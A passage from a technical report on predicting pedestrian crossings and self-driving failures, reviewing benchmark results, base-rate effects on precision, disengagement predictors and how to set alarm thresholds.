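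The benchmark uses two datasets. JAAD has 346 short clips from several countries, and PIE has six hours of video from Toronto in clear weather. Researchers use JAAD in two versions. The behaviour subset, JAADbeh, contains 686 pedestrians who crossed or looked as though they might. The full version, JAADall, adds 2,100 others, most of them well away from the road.

Li, Zhong and Müller compared MFT with 19 earlier methods. The highest accuracy was 94% on PIE, from Faster-PCPNet, and 74% on JAADbeh, from MFT. Comparing these results with a predictor that always gives the same answer shows that much of the gap comes from the mix of people in each dataset.

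| Dataset | Best constant answer | Accuracy of that answer | MFT's accuracy | MFT's area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAADbeh | Will cross | 63% | 74% | 0.70 |
| JAADall | Will not cross | about 82% | 93% | 0.96 |
| PIE | Will not cross | about 72% | 90% | 0.89 |

The 63% comes from an experiment in which Li and Müller removed the images from P-MFNet and left only pose, position and speed. The model then in effect predicted "crossing" for every clip in JAADbeh, and was right 63% of the time. The other two scores for a constant prediction follow from the number of pedestrians who crossed in each dataset. In 2021, no model in the benchmark scored above 62% on JAADbeh, so always predicting "crossing" would have beaten them all.

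MFT makes about 30% fewer errors than the constant answer on JAADbeh, and over 60% fewer on the other two. JAADbeh is harder because nearly everyone in it is close to the road and might cross. The extra people in JAADall are mostly easy to rule out, so adding them can hide worse performance on the pedestrians who do cross. Kotseruba and colleagues found that three quite different models all got the same 3% of crossing clips wrong in JAADbeh and the same 10% in JAADall, even though overall accuracy was higher on JAADall.

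PIE is also easier because, by Rasouli and Kotseruba's count, the car was stationary in 792 of the 1,255 test clips that ended in a crossing, often at a red light. It was going faster than 20 km/h in only 104. Someone who walks out in front of a stopped car is in little danger, so most of the successes on PIE are in cases where a prediction would hardly matter.

In the same study, PedFormer's average precision, which is precision averaged over all possible alarm thresholds, was 0.95 with the car stationary and 0.16 above 30 km/h. Part of this drop comes from the base-rate effect described earlier. Random guessing would score about 0.79 with the car stationary, because 79% of those clips ended in a crossing, and about 0.04 above 30 km/h. PedFormer was still much better than guessing at the higher speeds, but most of its alarms there would be false. The 0.16 is also quite uncertain, because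 that group had only 25 crossings.

Crossing is also rarer on real streets than in PIE. MFT's published precision and recall on PIE imply a false positive rate of about 7%. If one in 100 visible pedestrians crossed in front of the car, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall from 83% to about 11%. The response would then have to be mild and automatic, as with a base-rate warning.

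The benchmark's clips were also selected with hindsight, so that each ends one to two seconds before a known event. A vehicle doesn't know when the event will happen, so it has to keep predicting. Rasouli and Kotseruba checked whether predictions stayed the same throughout the last few seconds. When they counted a pedestrian as correctly predicted only if PedFormer was right in every clip of that person, its accuracy on PIE fell from 91% to 80%. A planner that acted on each new prediction might brake, release the brake and then brake again for the same person.

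A system can also score well because its task is easier. *VRU-CIPI* (Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and Tran, 2025) reports 96% accuracy using roadside cameras at two Florida intersections, but the system predicts which of two crosswalks a waiting person will use. That could help to time the signals, but an approaching car couldn't use it to predict whether someone is about to step out.

### Which cues help most

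Li, Zhong and Müller removed one group of inputs at a time from MFT and retrained it.

| Inputs | JAADbeh | JAADall | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 93% | 90% |
| Without the pedestrian's behaviour (gaze, gestures, walking or standing) | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| Without the car's motion | 70% | 91% | 83% |
| Without the surroundings (lights, crosswalks, lanes) | 69% | 88% | 87% |
| Position in the image only | 60% | 72% | 75% |

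Each group of inputs helps with prediction. Behaviour matters most on JAADbeh, where position helps little because nearly everyone is near the road. The surroundings matter most on JAADall, and the car's own motion matters most on PIE.

*PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on PIE with a different network. Removing the pedestrian's position reduced accuracy the most, by 8.6%, compared with 3.8% for the car's speed and 3.5% for body pose. Pose mattered only in the last few frames before crossing. The boy's path along the pavement is therefore probably a more useful early clue than his posture.

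The importance of the car's speed is a warning sign. A human was driving when the PIE videos were made, and human drivers slow down for people they expect to cross, so a network that receives the car's speed can pick up the driver's forecast. Azarmi and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given the car's speed tended to rely on its deceleration instead of the pedestrian's behaviour. A robotaxi has no human driver to copy. If its planner slows only when the predictor expects a crossing, and the predictor expects a crossing only when the car slows, the car may not slow in time. An operator should test its predictor on cases where the car had not yet begun to slow.

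Traffic context also seems to dominate in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses PSI, a dataset in which people watched driving videos, judged whether each pedestrian intended to cross, and explained why. Its small network reached 88% accuracy on the first version of PSI, which has 110 videos, and 73% on the more varied PSI 2.0, which has 204. Always giving the same answer would score about 60% on either version, going by the reported precision and recall.

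Removing the inputs that describe the traffic situation cut accuracy on the first version from 88% to 73%, far more than removing gaze or position did. But these inputs include encoded text as well as vehicle speeds and traffic density, and the text apparently comes from the annotators' explanations. Some of the gaze and hesitation inputs also come from written descriptions. The network may therefore be predicting an annotator's verdict from that annotator's own reasons. A vehicle would have no such text, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately it could predict.

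The same problem affects the paper's comparison with vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. ClipCross, which adapts one of these models to road crossings, scored 83% on the first version of PSI. Ashayer and colleagues' network scored five percentage points higher, but it used human descriptions. The researchers also mention attempts to use Google's Gemini 2.5 with no training on the task. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably understate what current models can do. A fair test would give them only video of streets they have not seen and require an answer within a fraction of a second.

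One of Ashayer and colleagues' examples resembles the case of the boy and the van. Parked cars hid the lower half of a pedestrian's body, and the network estimated a 23% probability of crossing. Its uncertainty scores stayed low, although much of the usual evidence was missing. When the researchers let the network withhold predictions for the 20% of cases that looked riskiest, accuracy on PSI 2.0 rose only from 71% to 75%. An operator could treat a withheld prediction as a reason to slow down, but at that accuracy the network would still be wrong in a quarter of the remaining cases.

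### Unfamiliar streets

An operator that expands to a new city needs a predictor that works on people and streets it was not trained on. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) trained eleven predictors on one dataset and tested them on another. All eleven got worse when moved between the PIE and JAAD datasets, and some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to the share of people who cross. The rankings also changed, and general video networks did about as well as networks designed for pedestrians, so a lead of a point or two on one benchmark is a poor reason to choose a predictor.

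In a more recent test of this kind, Azarmi and colleagues tested predictors trained on PIE on front-camera video from Waymo's public dataset, which was not in their training data. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 91% to 73%. Seven of the eight other methods scored between 62% and 65%, and the oldest scored 52%. Of the 184 pedestrians in this test, 129 did not cross, so always predicting "will not cross" would have scored 70%. With so few pedestrians, PIP-Net's three-point lead over that score could be due to chance.

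A predictor that always gives the same answer is useless for driving, and PIP-Net still did much better than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.71. But a predictor that performs very well on one city's footage may add very little in another. The test used published academic networks, so it doesn't measure how well Waymo's own software transfers. Before letting the planner rely on a predictor in a new city, an operator should score it on held-back video from that city and compare the result with always giving the same answer.

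Prediction can remain difficult even after training on local video. For *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) collected footage of over 5,000 pedestrians in dense Indian traffic, where many people cross away from signals and vehicles seldom yield. They used 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The best of eight existing methods, PCPA, had an area under the curve of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on the PIE dataset and 0.79 on the JAAD dataset.

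Pedestrians in the Indian footage often hesitate, pause or change direction after they have started to cross, depending on what the vehicles do. The car was also moving more, with a median speed of 30 km/h. PCPA's area under the curve was 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night. Partial occlusion made hardly any difference, at 0.71 compared with 0.72. That result only covers people who were visible to the camera at least part of the time, so it doesn't show that a predictor would work for someone who is completely hidden.

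### Looking further ahead

At 25 miles per hour, each extra second of warning gives the car another 11 metres to react, but predictions made further ahead are less accurate. On PIE, Kotseruba and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 20% as the horizon increased from one second to two. They saw no such trend on JAADall, probably because the people far from the road are easy to classify at any horizon.

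Azarmi and colleagues tested PIP-Net on predictions up to four seconds ahead. Its area under the curve fell by 6.6% between one second and two, and its scores kept falling after that. In a version with three cameras, watching people for longer usually helped. But at four seconds, accuracy was lower after 40 frames of observation than after 30, because the network predicted that some people would cross who then did not. A person can change their mind in four seconds, or may not have decided yet. Even better software can't detect a decision that hasn't been made, which is one reason for the accuracy ceiling.

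A longer horizon is still useful if the response is mild. With four seconds' warning, the car can lift off the accelerator on weak evidence and speed up again if nothing happens. If it has only one second, it may need to brake hard, which should require stronger evidence. The alarm threshold should therefore vary with the horizon.

### What prediction added on a test track

Benchmark scores don't show whether a forecast changes what the car does. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) describes how the European BRAVE project tested this with an automated car and dummies on a French track.

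In one test, a dummy pedestrian moved beside the road in full view, stopped, and turned its head towards the car before crossing. The software detected the face and predicted from it that the pedestrian would cross. The car slowed smoothly from 40 km/h and stopped six to seven metres short. The test shows what a car can do with a correct forecast, but not how often the forecast would be correct, since a real pedestrian may look at a car and not cross, or step out without looking.

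In another test, a dummy representing an adult came out from behind a parked car at a walking pace of 5 km/h. The car was travelling at 40 km/h and stopped with three centimetres to spare. Prediction did not help, because the dummy was hidden until it came out. A running child would have left the car less time to stop.

The boy in the earlier example falls between these two tests, because he was in view before the van hid him. Software that kept track of him and his direction while he was hidden could slow the car before he reappeared. The benchmarks barely test this ability, because only 1% to 2% of their samples show a pedestrian who is at least partly hidden in more than half of the frames. An operator could test it directly by replaying recordings of people who walk behind parked vehicles and checking whether the car slows before they come out. Only a precaution based on the place can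 help a child who was behind the van all along.

### Cyclists and other drivers

BRAVE offers little evidence on predicting cyclists. The car detected a dummy cyclist 100 metres away, followed it and overtook safely, but the team used no predictive system because the dummy could only ride straight ahead. Real cyclists look over their shoulders, signal and lean before they turn. The researchers called for dummies that can do the same, since a track test can't show whether software notices these cues if the dummy never gives them.

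BRAVE's software had more information to predict from in the cut-in tests, where a dummy car merged into the lane in front of the automated car. The automated car was closing on it at 40 km/h. The software recognised the lane change after 0.77 seconds on average, compared with 1.56 seconds for a simpler method that extrapolates the other car's current motion. The researchers put the human average at about 1.08 seconds. At that closing speed, the gap between the cars shrinks by about 3.4 metres in the 0.31 seconds between the software's average and the human one. The track's operator reported that BRAVE's car was the only one it had tested that avoided a collision by itself in the hardest version of the test. However, the researchers warn that developers can tune a system to known scenarios like these.

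At a simulated intersection, the automated car slowed when another vehicle approached from the side. About two seconds later, it detected that the other vehicle was turning out of its way and sped up again. The first, cautious prediction was wrong, but it delayed the car only slightly. Slowing at first is a sensible way to use an uncertain prediction of another driver, provided the car behind also has room to slow.

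BRAVE did not test red-light running, but a car's speed and distance from the stop line can give some warning of it. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour, 30 metres before the line, would need to brake hard, at about 5.3 metres per second squared, to stop in time. If it hasn't started braking by then, it will probably enter the intersection about 1.7 seconds later. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the driver is distracted, drunk or in a hurry, but the robotaxi needs a clear view of the approaching car, which a lorry waiting in the next lane can block until the last moment.

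## Predicting that the vehicle is about to fail

Even with a perfect forecast of the boy's path, we wouldn't know whether the robotaxi will stop in time. Some researchers therefore try to predict the vehicle's failure directly. They train a model on recordings of automated driving that ended in a disengagement, so that it recognises the seconds that lead up to one. They don't have to explain why the vehicle fails, and the model can in principle pick up any warning sign, from a planner that keeps changing its plan to a crowded crossing. But the model learns whatever distinguishes these recordings from normal driving, which may have little to do with the cause of the failure.

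### Learning from past disengagements

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) was an early attempt to score how hard each scene is for the driving software. It trained a network to predict a human driver's steering and speed from a front camera, and labelled a scene hazardous if the prediction was too far from what the human did, for instance by 10 degrees of steering or 5 km/h. A second network learned to predict whether a hazardous scene would occur within the next two seconds. Handing the hardest scenes to a human removed more errors than handing over at regular intervals. But a prediction that differs from the human's driving isn't always a mistake. The driving network "failed" especially often at intersections, partly because it wasn't given the driver's intended route.

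*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, used real disengagements instead. They came from six months of test drives of BMW's prototype automated cars on city streets and highways around Munich, with a safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn counted every disengagement as a failure, whether the system or the driver initiated it, while accepting that some would not have ended in a crash. The labels cost almost nothing because the safety drivers had to be in the cars anyway.

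Kuhn turned the recordings into training data as follows:

1. Take the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and label them "failure".
2. Pick an equal number of ten-second sequences at random from driving that continued without a disengagement, and label them "success".
3. Cut every sequence into overlapping three-second samples, which keep the label of their sequence.
4. Train on 80% of the data, use 10% to tune the model, and hold back 10% for testing.

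The trained model produces a failure probability ten times a second. Averaging over the last three seconds removes brief spikes.

Kuhn chose ten seconds because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in that time, so the obstacle that causes a disengagement may still be far away when the ten seconds begin. But the labels are crude. If a child runs out in the last second, the nine seconds before that are still labelled "failure". The model has to look for a warning sign in a street where nothing has happened yet, and can only find features of the street itself.

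### Vehicle state, planned path and camera

Kuhn trained a separate network on each of three inputs.

The vehicle state consists of the car's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and turning rate. On average, the cars drove more slowly before a disengagement than in normal driving, and they began braking about six seconds before it. The network apparently relied on this. The uneventful sequences it wrongly flagged had about half the average speed of those it classified correctly. It also had trouble with left turns.

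The planned path is the driving software's route for the next three seconds, recalculated ten times a second. If the software can't settle on a manoeuvre, successive plans contradict each other while the car is still going straight. In one recording, the software kept planning a move to the left lane, with sharper and sharper turns, until it planned to stop and the safety driver took over. Planned paths averaged about 25 degrees on the thesis's measure of curvature in normal driving, and more than 45 degrees in the four seconds before a disengagement. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2021) introduced planned paths as an input for failure prediction.

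For the camera input, Kuhn subtracted images taken one second apart, which removed most of the unchanging scene and made moving objects stand out. Kuhn then took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it to classify the resulting images.

Finally, Kuhn combined the three networks by averaging their probabilities with equal weight.

| Input | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
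|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.85 |
| Planned path | 79.6% | 0.87 |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.92 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.96 |

The combination worked better than any single input because the networks made different mistakes. The planned path was more useful than the vehicle state four to seven seconds before a failure, when the software was already changing the planned path but the car had not yet reacted. In the last three seconds, the vehicle state was slightly better. Camera and planned path together reached 88.8%, so adding the vehicle state made little difference.

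The combined model flagged over 86% of failures seven seconds before the disengagement, with a false positive rate under 15%. A version that did not use the planned path, described in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), was over 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of 20%.

Kuhn also rebuilt two earlier methods that don't learn from recorded failures. One runs a second driving model alongside the first and treats a difference between their steering outputs as a warning. In its original study, it predicted a Tesla's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. On BMW's data, its area under the curve was 0.58, not much better than guessing.

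Kuhn's own model could lose accuracy in the same way on another vehicle, because it was trained on the failures of one prototype. A software update can also make the model less accurate, since it removes some failures and may introduce others. The operator then has to collect new disengagements to retrain the model, which takes longer the rarer the update has made them.

### What 86% recall means on the road

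Half of the sequences in Kuhn's test set ended in a disengagement. The tests of the vehicle-state and camera networks used 255 sequences that ended in a disengagement and 255 that did not, and the test of the combined model used a slightly larger set built the same way. With this even split, 86% recall and a 15% false positive rate mean that about 85% of alarms are correct.

On the road, failures are much rarer than that. Suppose a test car has one failure an hour, and the predictor gives one answer for each ten-second window. There are 360 windows in an hour, so the base rate is 1/360. Bayes' rule, in the form used earlier for precision, gives

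precision = (0.86 × 1/360) / (0.86 × 1/360 + 0.15 × 359/360) ≈ 1.6%.

The 359 uneventful windows produce about 54 false alarms an hour (0.15 × 359). Neighbouring windows look alike, so these alarms would probably merge into fewer, longer ones. They would still add up to about nine minutes an hour.

The share of alarms that are true would be far smaller for crashes that injure someone. Waymo's cars have had about one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, as calculated earlier from the company's figures. At an assumed average of 15 mph, 39 million miles take 2.6 million hours, or about 930 million windows. If Kuhn's recall and false positive rate applied to these crashes, about one alarm in 160 million would be true.

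| Failure to predict | Share of alarms that are true | Most false alarms allowed if half of all alarms must be true |
|---|---|---|
| One per hour | 1.6% | One per 70 minutes |
| One per 100 hours | 0.016% | One per 116 hours |
| One pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles | 1 in 160 million | One per 3 million hours |

Kuhn trained the model on disengagements, so its performance on injury crashes is unknown. But the last row of the table hardly depends on the model. Even with perfect recall, an alarm for pedestrian injuries would be trustworthy only if it gave no more than about one false alarm per 2.6 million hours of driving. No system that interprets people's behaviour from camera images is likely to come close to that. An operator that wants event alarms has to use them for more common events, such as hard braking or near-misses.

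By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by the recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.86/0.15, or about 5.7. With one failure an hour, the chance of a failure in the next window rises from one in 360 to about one in 64. This is a weaker signal than the tenfold crash rate on the invented school streets, but those streets contained only 20% of the crashes. The alarms cover 86% of the failures while sounding about 15% of the time.

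That makes the predictor suitable for a mild, automatic response. Kuhn suggests switching to a more cautious driving mode when the failure probability crosses a threshold. If the car normally drove at 25 mph and slowed to 20 mph during alarms, an hour's journey would take a little over two minutes longer. Driving at 20 mph the whole way would add 15 minutes. The benefit might be smaller in practice, because the BMW cars were often already moving slowly before a disengagement.

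### Takeovers in ordinary driving

Two 2026 studies tested prediction on people driving their own cars with driver assistance. Their measure differs slightly from Kuhn's because these drivers can take over at any time and for any reason.

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 162 hours of driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers. It includes video of the road and the driver, along with the car's signals. The task is to predict from the last five seconds of data whether the driver will take over within the next three. The people in the test set don't appear in the training data.

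The benchmark has two versions of this task. In the detection version, the predictor receives the driver's braking, accelerating and steering inputs. Drivers often start one of these actions before the assistance switches off, so the predictor may be detecting a takeover that has already begun. The anticipation version excludes those inputs and ends each observation at least one second before the driver's first action.

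| False alarms per hour | Takeovers caught, detection | Takeovers caught, anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 2% |
| 2 | 32% | 2% |

The figures are for the best model in each cell. At one false alarm an hour, the best anticipation model caught two of the 92 takeovers and raised about 16 false alarms. Almost all the detection version's success therefore came from input that showed the driver acting. Wang and colleagues tried larger models and up to a minute of history, but neither helped much. They concluded that the recorded signals contain little advance information about takeovers, and suggested measuring gaze or physiology instead. The 92 takeovers came from only 20 drivers, but results were similar in a second group with 160 takeovers.

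The high frequency of takeovers also makes the detection results look better. Drivers in the test set took over about 13 times an hour, so at one false alarm an hour, nearly 80% of the alarms were correct. If the event were a real failure that happened once an hour, the same recall with one false alarm an hour would mean three to four false alarms for each correct one.

Openpilot, the driver-assistance software that steered most of these cars, already estimates the probability of its own disengagement. On the five test routes with the necessary logs, these estimates had an average precision of 0.29 in the detection version of the benchmark, compared with 0.77 for a fairly simple model from the benchmark and 0.12 for guessing. Those routes had only 30 takeovers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

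Much of the gap between Kuhn's 86% and the benchmark's 28% comes from the false-alarm budget, since Kuhn's false positive rate amounts to about 54 false alarms an hour. But the budget and the rarity of takeovers don't explain the whole gap. If 3.5% of windows preceded a takeover, as in the anticipation version, Kuhn's recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 17%, while the best anticipation model averaged 7%.

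The safety driver's own braking probably doesn't explain Kuhn's result at seven seconds, because it would normally start much later, but it may partly explain the vehicle-state network's improvement in the last three seconds. The remaining gap is more likely because BMW's safety drivers took over mainly when a scene was difficult, and difficult scenes look different from easy ones. An owner, by contrast, may take over simply to turn into a side street.

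In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) show how common such takeovers are. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and sorted them using the video and the car's signals. About 60% accompanied a turn, a lane change, or a stop for a traffic light or sign. Drivers probably planned most of these or took over to do something the system wasn't built to do, so these takeovers are weak evidence of whether the system had failed. The reasons for a takeover are also hard to judge from a recording. When members of the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

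Wang and Zhou therefore tested prediction only in cases where the car is gaining on the vehicle ahead. They compared 308 episodes in which the assistance disengaged within three seconds with 1,268 from the same drives in which it stayed on. Their model uses the car's speed, how fast it is gaining on the vehicle ahead, and the ratio of that closing speed to the gap. It also estimates how a human driver would have braked over the previous second and checks whether the car is now closing in more urgently than that driver would have allowed.

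At the strictest reported setting, the model detected 102 of the 308 disengagements (33%) and wrongly flagged 29 of the 1,268 other episodes (2.3%). Half of the correct alarms came no more than a second before the disengagement, and only 61 disengagements (20%) had at least one second of warning. Looser settings detected 48% of disengagements with a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, and 58% with a rate of 11.6%. The comparison with human braking added little, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.756 to 0.765.

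The 2.3% is a share of selected episodes, not a rate per hour of driving. To convert it to an hourly rate, an operator would have to count how often its cars gain on another vehicle in this way. With 20 such episodes an hour, for example, the model would sound a false alarm about once every two hours. Precision depends on the share of episodes that end in a disengagement. Because of how the researchers chose the episodes, that share was about one in five in the sample, and 78% of alarms were right. If only one in 100 episodes ended in a disengagement, 13% of alarms would be right.

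The most dangerous moment may come after the disengagement. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) kept falling until about 1.2 seconds afterwards. An alarm one second before the disengagement could therefore come roughly two seconds before the most dangerous moment. Automatic braking can slow the vehicle considerably in that time, but a person who was looking elsewhere probably can't.

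### Choosing a threshold from a false-alarm budget

An operator that sends alarms to people should first decide how many false alarms those people can tolerate, because they stop responding promptly if they get too many. If the limit is one per vehicle per hour, then with ten-second windows the false positive rate can be at most 1/360, or about 0.28%.

The operator then runs the predictor on ordinary driving that was not used to train it. A hundred hours of driving contains 36,000 windows, nearly all of which will be uneventful. The operator ranks the uneventful windows by score and sets the threshold at the hundredth highest score, which gives about one false alarm an hour. Finally, the operator measures recall on separate recordings, counting only alarms that came early enough for someone to act on.

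An operator can't use Kuhn's published 86% to predict recall at one false alarm an hour, because the test set is too small. That corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.28%, at which the 255 uneventful sequences would produce 0.7 false alarms on average. Even if they produced none, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 1.2%, or about four false alarms an hour.

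The lower the false-alarm rate an operator allows, the more driving it needs to measure that rate. An operator has to count about 100 false alarms to know their rate to within roughly 20%. That takes 100 hours of driving at one false alarm an hour, and 10,000 hours at one per 100 hours. A large fleet drives 10,000 hours in a day or two, but a small test programme may need months. The operator should repeat the measurement after each major software update.

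Allowing more false alarms may not improve recall much. In the detection version of BATON, going from 0.5 to 2 false alarms an hour increased recall only from 27% to 32%. On those figures, an operator would do better to keep the stricter limit and spare its supervisors three quarters of the false alarms.

For automatic responses, the operator can set the threshold for the probability of a failure, *p*, at *C*/*B*, where *B* is the harm that a response would prevent if the failure is coming and *C* is the harm that the response itself would cause. Above this threshold, the expected harm prevented, *pB*, is greater than *C*.

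The operator can't use the model's score directly as *p*, because Kuhn trained the model on data in which half the sequences were failures. Even if the score is well calibrated on such data, the operator has to multiply the odds it implies by the odds of a failure on the road, which are 1 to 359 with one failure an hour. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a probability of 0.28%, a score of 0.9 to 2.4%, and a score of 0.99 to 22%.

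Suppose that when a failure is coming, easing off the accelerator prevents 1,000 times as much harm as it causes. The car should then ease off whenever the probability of failure is above 0.1%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.26. Hard braking causes more harm, because the car behind may run into the robotaxi. If it prevents only five times as much harm as it causes, the threshold is 20%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.99. The same predictor can therefore trigger gentle slowing many times an hour and hard braking almost never.

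### Crowded junctions or sudden acts

Kuhn's recall is measured over all disengagements, regardless of cause. For failures caused by road users, an operator needs to know whether the model predicts the road user's action or only detects the kind of place where such actions happen.

The evidence suggests that failure predictions depend mostly on where the vehicle is. According to *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, the camera network detects generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead. The vehicle-state network detects sudden braking or swerving immediately before the failure, when the car is already reacting. In examples from the thesis, the camera networks based their failure predictions on traffic lights, vehicles in front and a construction crane.

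In one of the thesis's recordings, a car cuts in from the right at an intersection, and BMW's car disengages. In the images from the last three seconds, the traffic lights stand out first, and the other car becomes visible only later. A correct warning seven seconds ahead would almost certainly have been based on the intersection, since the other car had not yet begun its manoeuvre. Kuhn also writes that some failures, such as those caused by pedestrians moving suddenly, are inherently random, which makes it difficult to improve accuracy further.

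Kuhn chose the uneventful sequences at random, which is a fair way to estimate the average false positive rate but favours a model that recognises places. Most randomly chosen driving is easy, so a model can score well by distinguishing busy junctions from open roads, even if it can't tell a junction where someone is about to cut in from the same junction when it is quiet.

A model can also have a high overall recall and still miss many sudden acts. Suppose 80% of disengagements come from difficult scenes and 20% from sudden acts. A model that flags 95% of the first group and 50% of the second has an overall recall of 86%. It may have flagged many of those sudden acts only because they happened in places where it sounds an alarm anyway.

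Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers in ordinary driving that showed signs of danger, such as a low time to collision, hard braking or drifting out of the lane. In 43% of them the car was rapidly gaining on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In 13% the recorded data on the vehicle ahead didn't match the video, for example because that vehicle was missing or appeared late. A growing difference in speed can give a few seconds' warning if the sensors track the vehicle ahead properly, but a cut-in gives no warning until the other driver starts to move over.

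In the case of the boy and the van, the robotaxi is 78 metres away seven seconds before it would reach him. The camera may show parked cars, a van and children on the pavement. An alarm at that point would be useful if it made the car slow down, even though the model couldn't predict that this boy would run out. The alarm would be just as likely to sound on the many afternoons when nobody ran out.

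An operator can test how much its predictor adds to a map by comparing each failure with several uneventful passes through the same place, at a similar time of day and speed, and checking whether the predictor scores the failure higher. It should also label the failures by cause and calculate recall separately for crossing pedestrians, cut-ins, red-light running and faults in the system itself. If the predictor doesn't score the failures higher than the matched passes, a speed map can provide much the same benefit and is cheaper to run and easier to check.

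## Estimating the highest accuracy prediction could reach

A predictor may fail to distinguish a junction where someone is about to cut in from the same junction when no one is, either because it is badly built or because its inputs contain nothing that separates the two cases. Better software fixes the first problem, but the second requires another sensor or a lower speed. An operator therefore needs some idea of the accuracy ceiling, the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the same information.

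To calculate it, sort situations by everything the predictor can observe, take the probability of the likelier outcome in each, and average. Suppose the pedestrians near a kerb are as follows:

- 20% are stepping towards the road, and cross with probability 0.9
- 30% are standing at the kerb, and cross with probability 0.4
- 50% are walking along the pavement, and cross with probability 0.02

The best predictor predicts "will cross" for people stepping towards the road and "will not cross" for everyone else. It is right 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 85% of the time, and more training data cannot raise that figure. Statisticians call the remaining 15% the Bayes error. If η is the probability of crossing given what the predictor observes, the Bayes error is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η.

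Now suppose a better camera shows where the people standing at the kerb are looking, and half of them turn out to cross with probability 0.75 and half with probability 0.05. The pedestrians behave exactly as before, with an average probability of 0.4, but the accuracy ceiling rises to 92.5%. The ceiling therefore depends on what information is available and how far ahead the prediction is made. Four seconds earlier, it would probably have been lower for the same people, because some of them had not yet decided whether to cross.

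Accuracy is also the wrong target for a car that must not miss anyone. The predictor with 85% accuracy catches only 58% of crossings. Flagging the people standing at the kerb as well raises recall to 97%, but raises the false positive rate from 3% to 29% and lowers accuracy to 79%. With the gaze camera, the best predictor could catch 94% of crossings at a false positive rate of 8%, so more information helps even when the operator cares only about recall and false alarms.

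When failures are rare, the accuracy ceiling is nearly useless, because a device that never sounds an alarm is almost always right. A limit on precision is more informative. An alarm's precision is the average probability of failure over the moments it flags, so it can't exceed the highest of those probabilities. If children who look and move like the boy beside the van run out on one pass in 10,000, an alarm about such a child will be right once in 10,000 times, even if the model is perfect.

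### Uncertainty that more data can remove

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data or a better model would remove it, and aleatoric if neither would. Surprisal can help measure both. The surprisal of an event is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the event's forecast probability. A crossing forecast as 50% likely has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one forecast as 2% likely has a surprisal of 5.6 bits.

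A model's average surprisal splits into two parts:

average surprisal = entropy + model error.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Model error (in statistics, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra surprisal from using the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model gives the people standing at the kerb a 10% chance of crossing when the true chance is 40%. Its average surprisal is 1.42 bits, of which 0.97 is entropy and 0.45 is model error. More training could remove the model error, but only new information can reduce the entropy. The gaze camera would cut it to 0.55 bits.

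On a real street nobody knows the true probability, so researchers often train several models and compare them. If every model gives a 50% chance, the uncertainty looks irreducible. If half the models give 95% and half give 5%, the average is again 50%, but more data would probably settle the disagreement. In that case, the disagreement accounts for 0.71 of the 1 bit of total uncertainty. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) used information theory to split the uncertainty of motion forecasts into these two parts, and found both to be useful indicators of prediction error.

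This method's weakness is that models trained on the same recordings can agree and all be wrong. Even when they are right, they share the same inputs, so their agreement doesn't show what a camera on the far side of the van would add.

The same caution applies to estimates of how uncertainty grows with the prediction horizon. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that estimated uncertainty in highway traffic was small at short horizons and then rose steeply, spanning several orders of magnitude. Some of that rise occurs because the model builds each path step by step, accumulating uncertainty as it goes. The highest accuracy possible in real traffic may therefore fall more slowly with the horizon than these estimates suggest.

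### Finding when an event became surprising

Waymo's researchers use surprise to find the moment when a road user stopped behaving as expected. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) used a network that forecasts a probability distribution over each road user's future positions. They measured surprise by comparing a road user's actual position with the forecast made a second or two earlier.

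Plain surprisal works poorly for this because it is above zero even when the most likely outcome happens, and for positions on a road it depends on how finely the analyst divides the space. The researchers replaced it with Residual Information, the logarithm of the ratio of the most likely outcome's probability to the actual outcome's probability. For someone at the kerb with a 40% chance of crossing, waiting scores zero and crossing scores 0.6 bits. For the boy on the pavement, with a 2% chance, crossing scores 5.6 bits.

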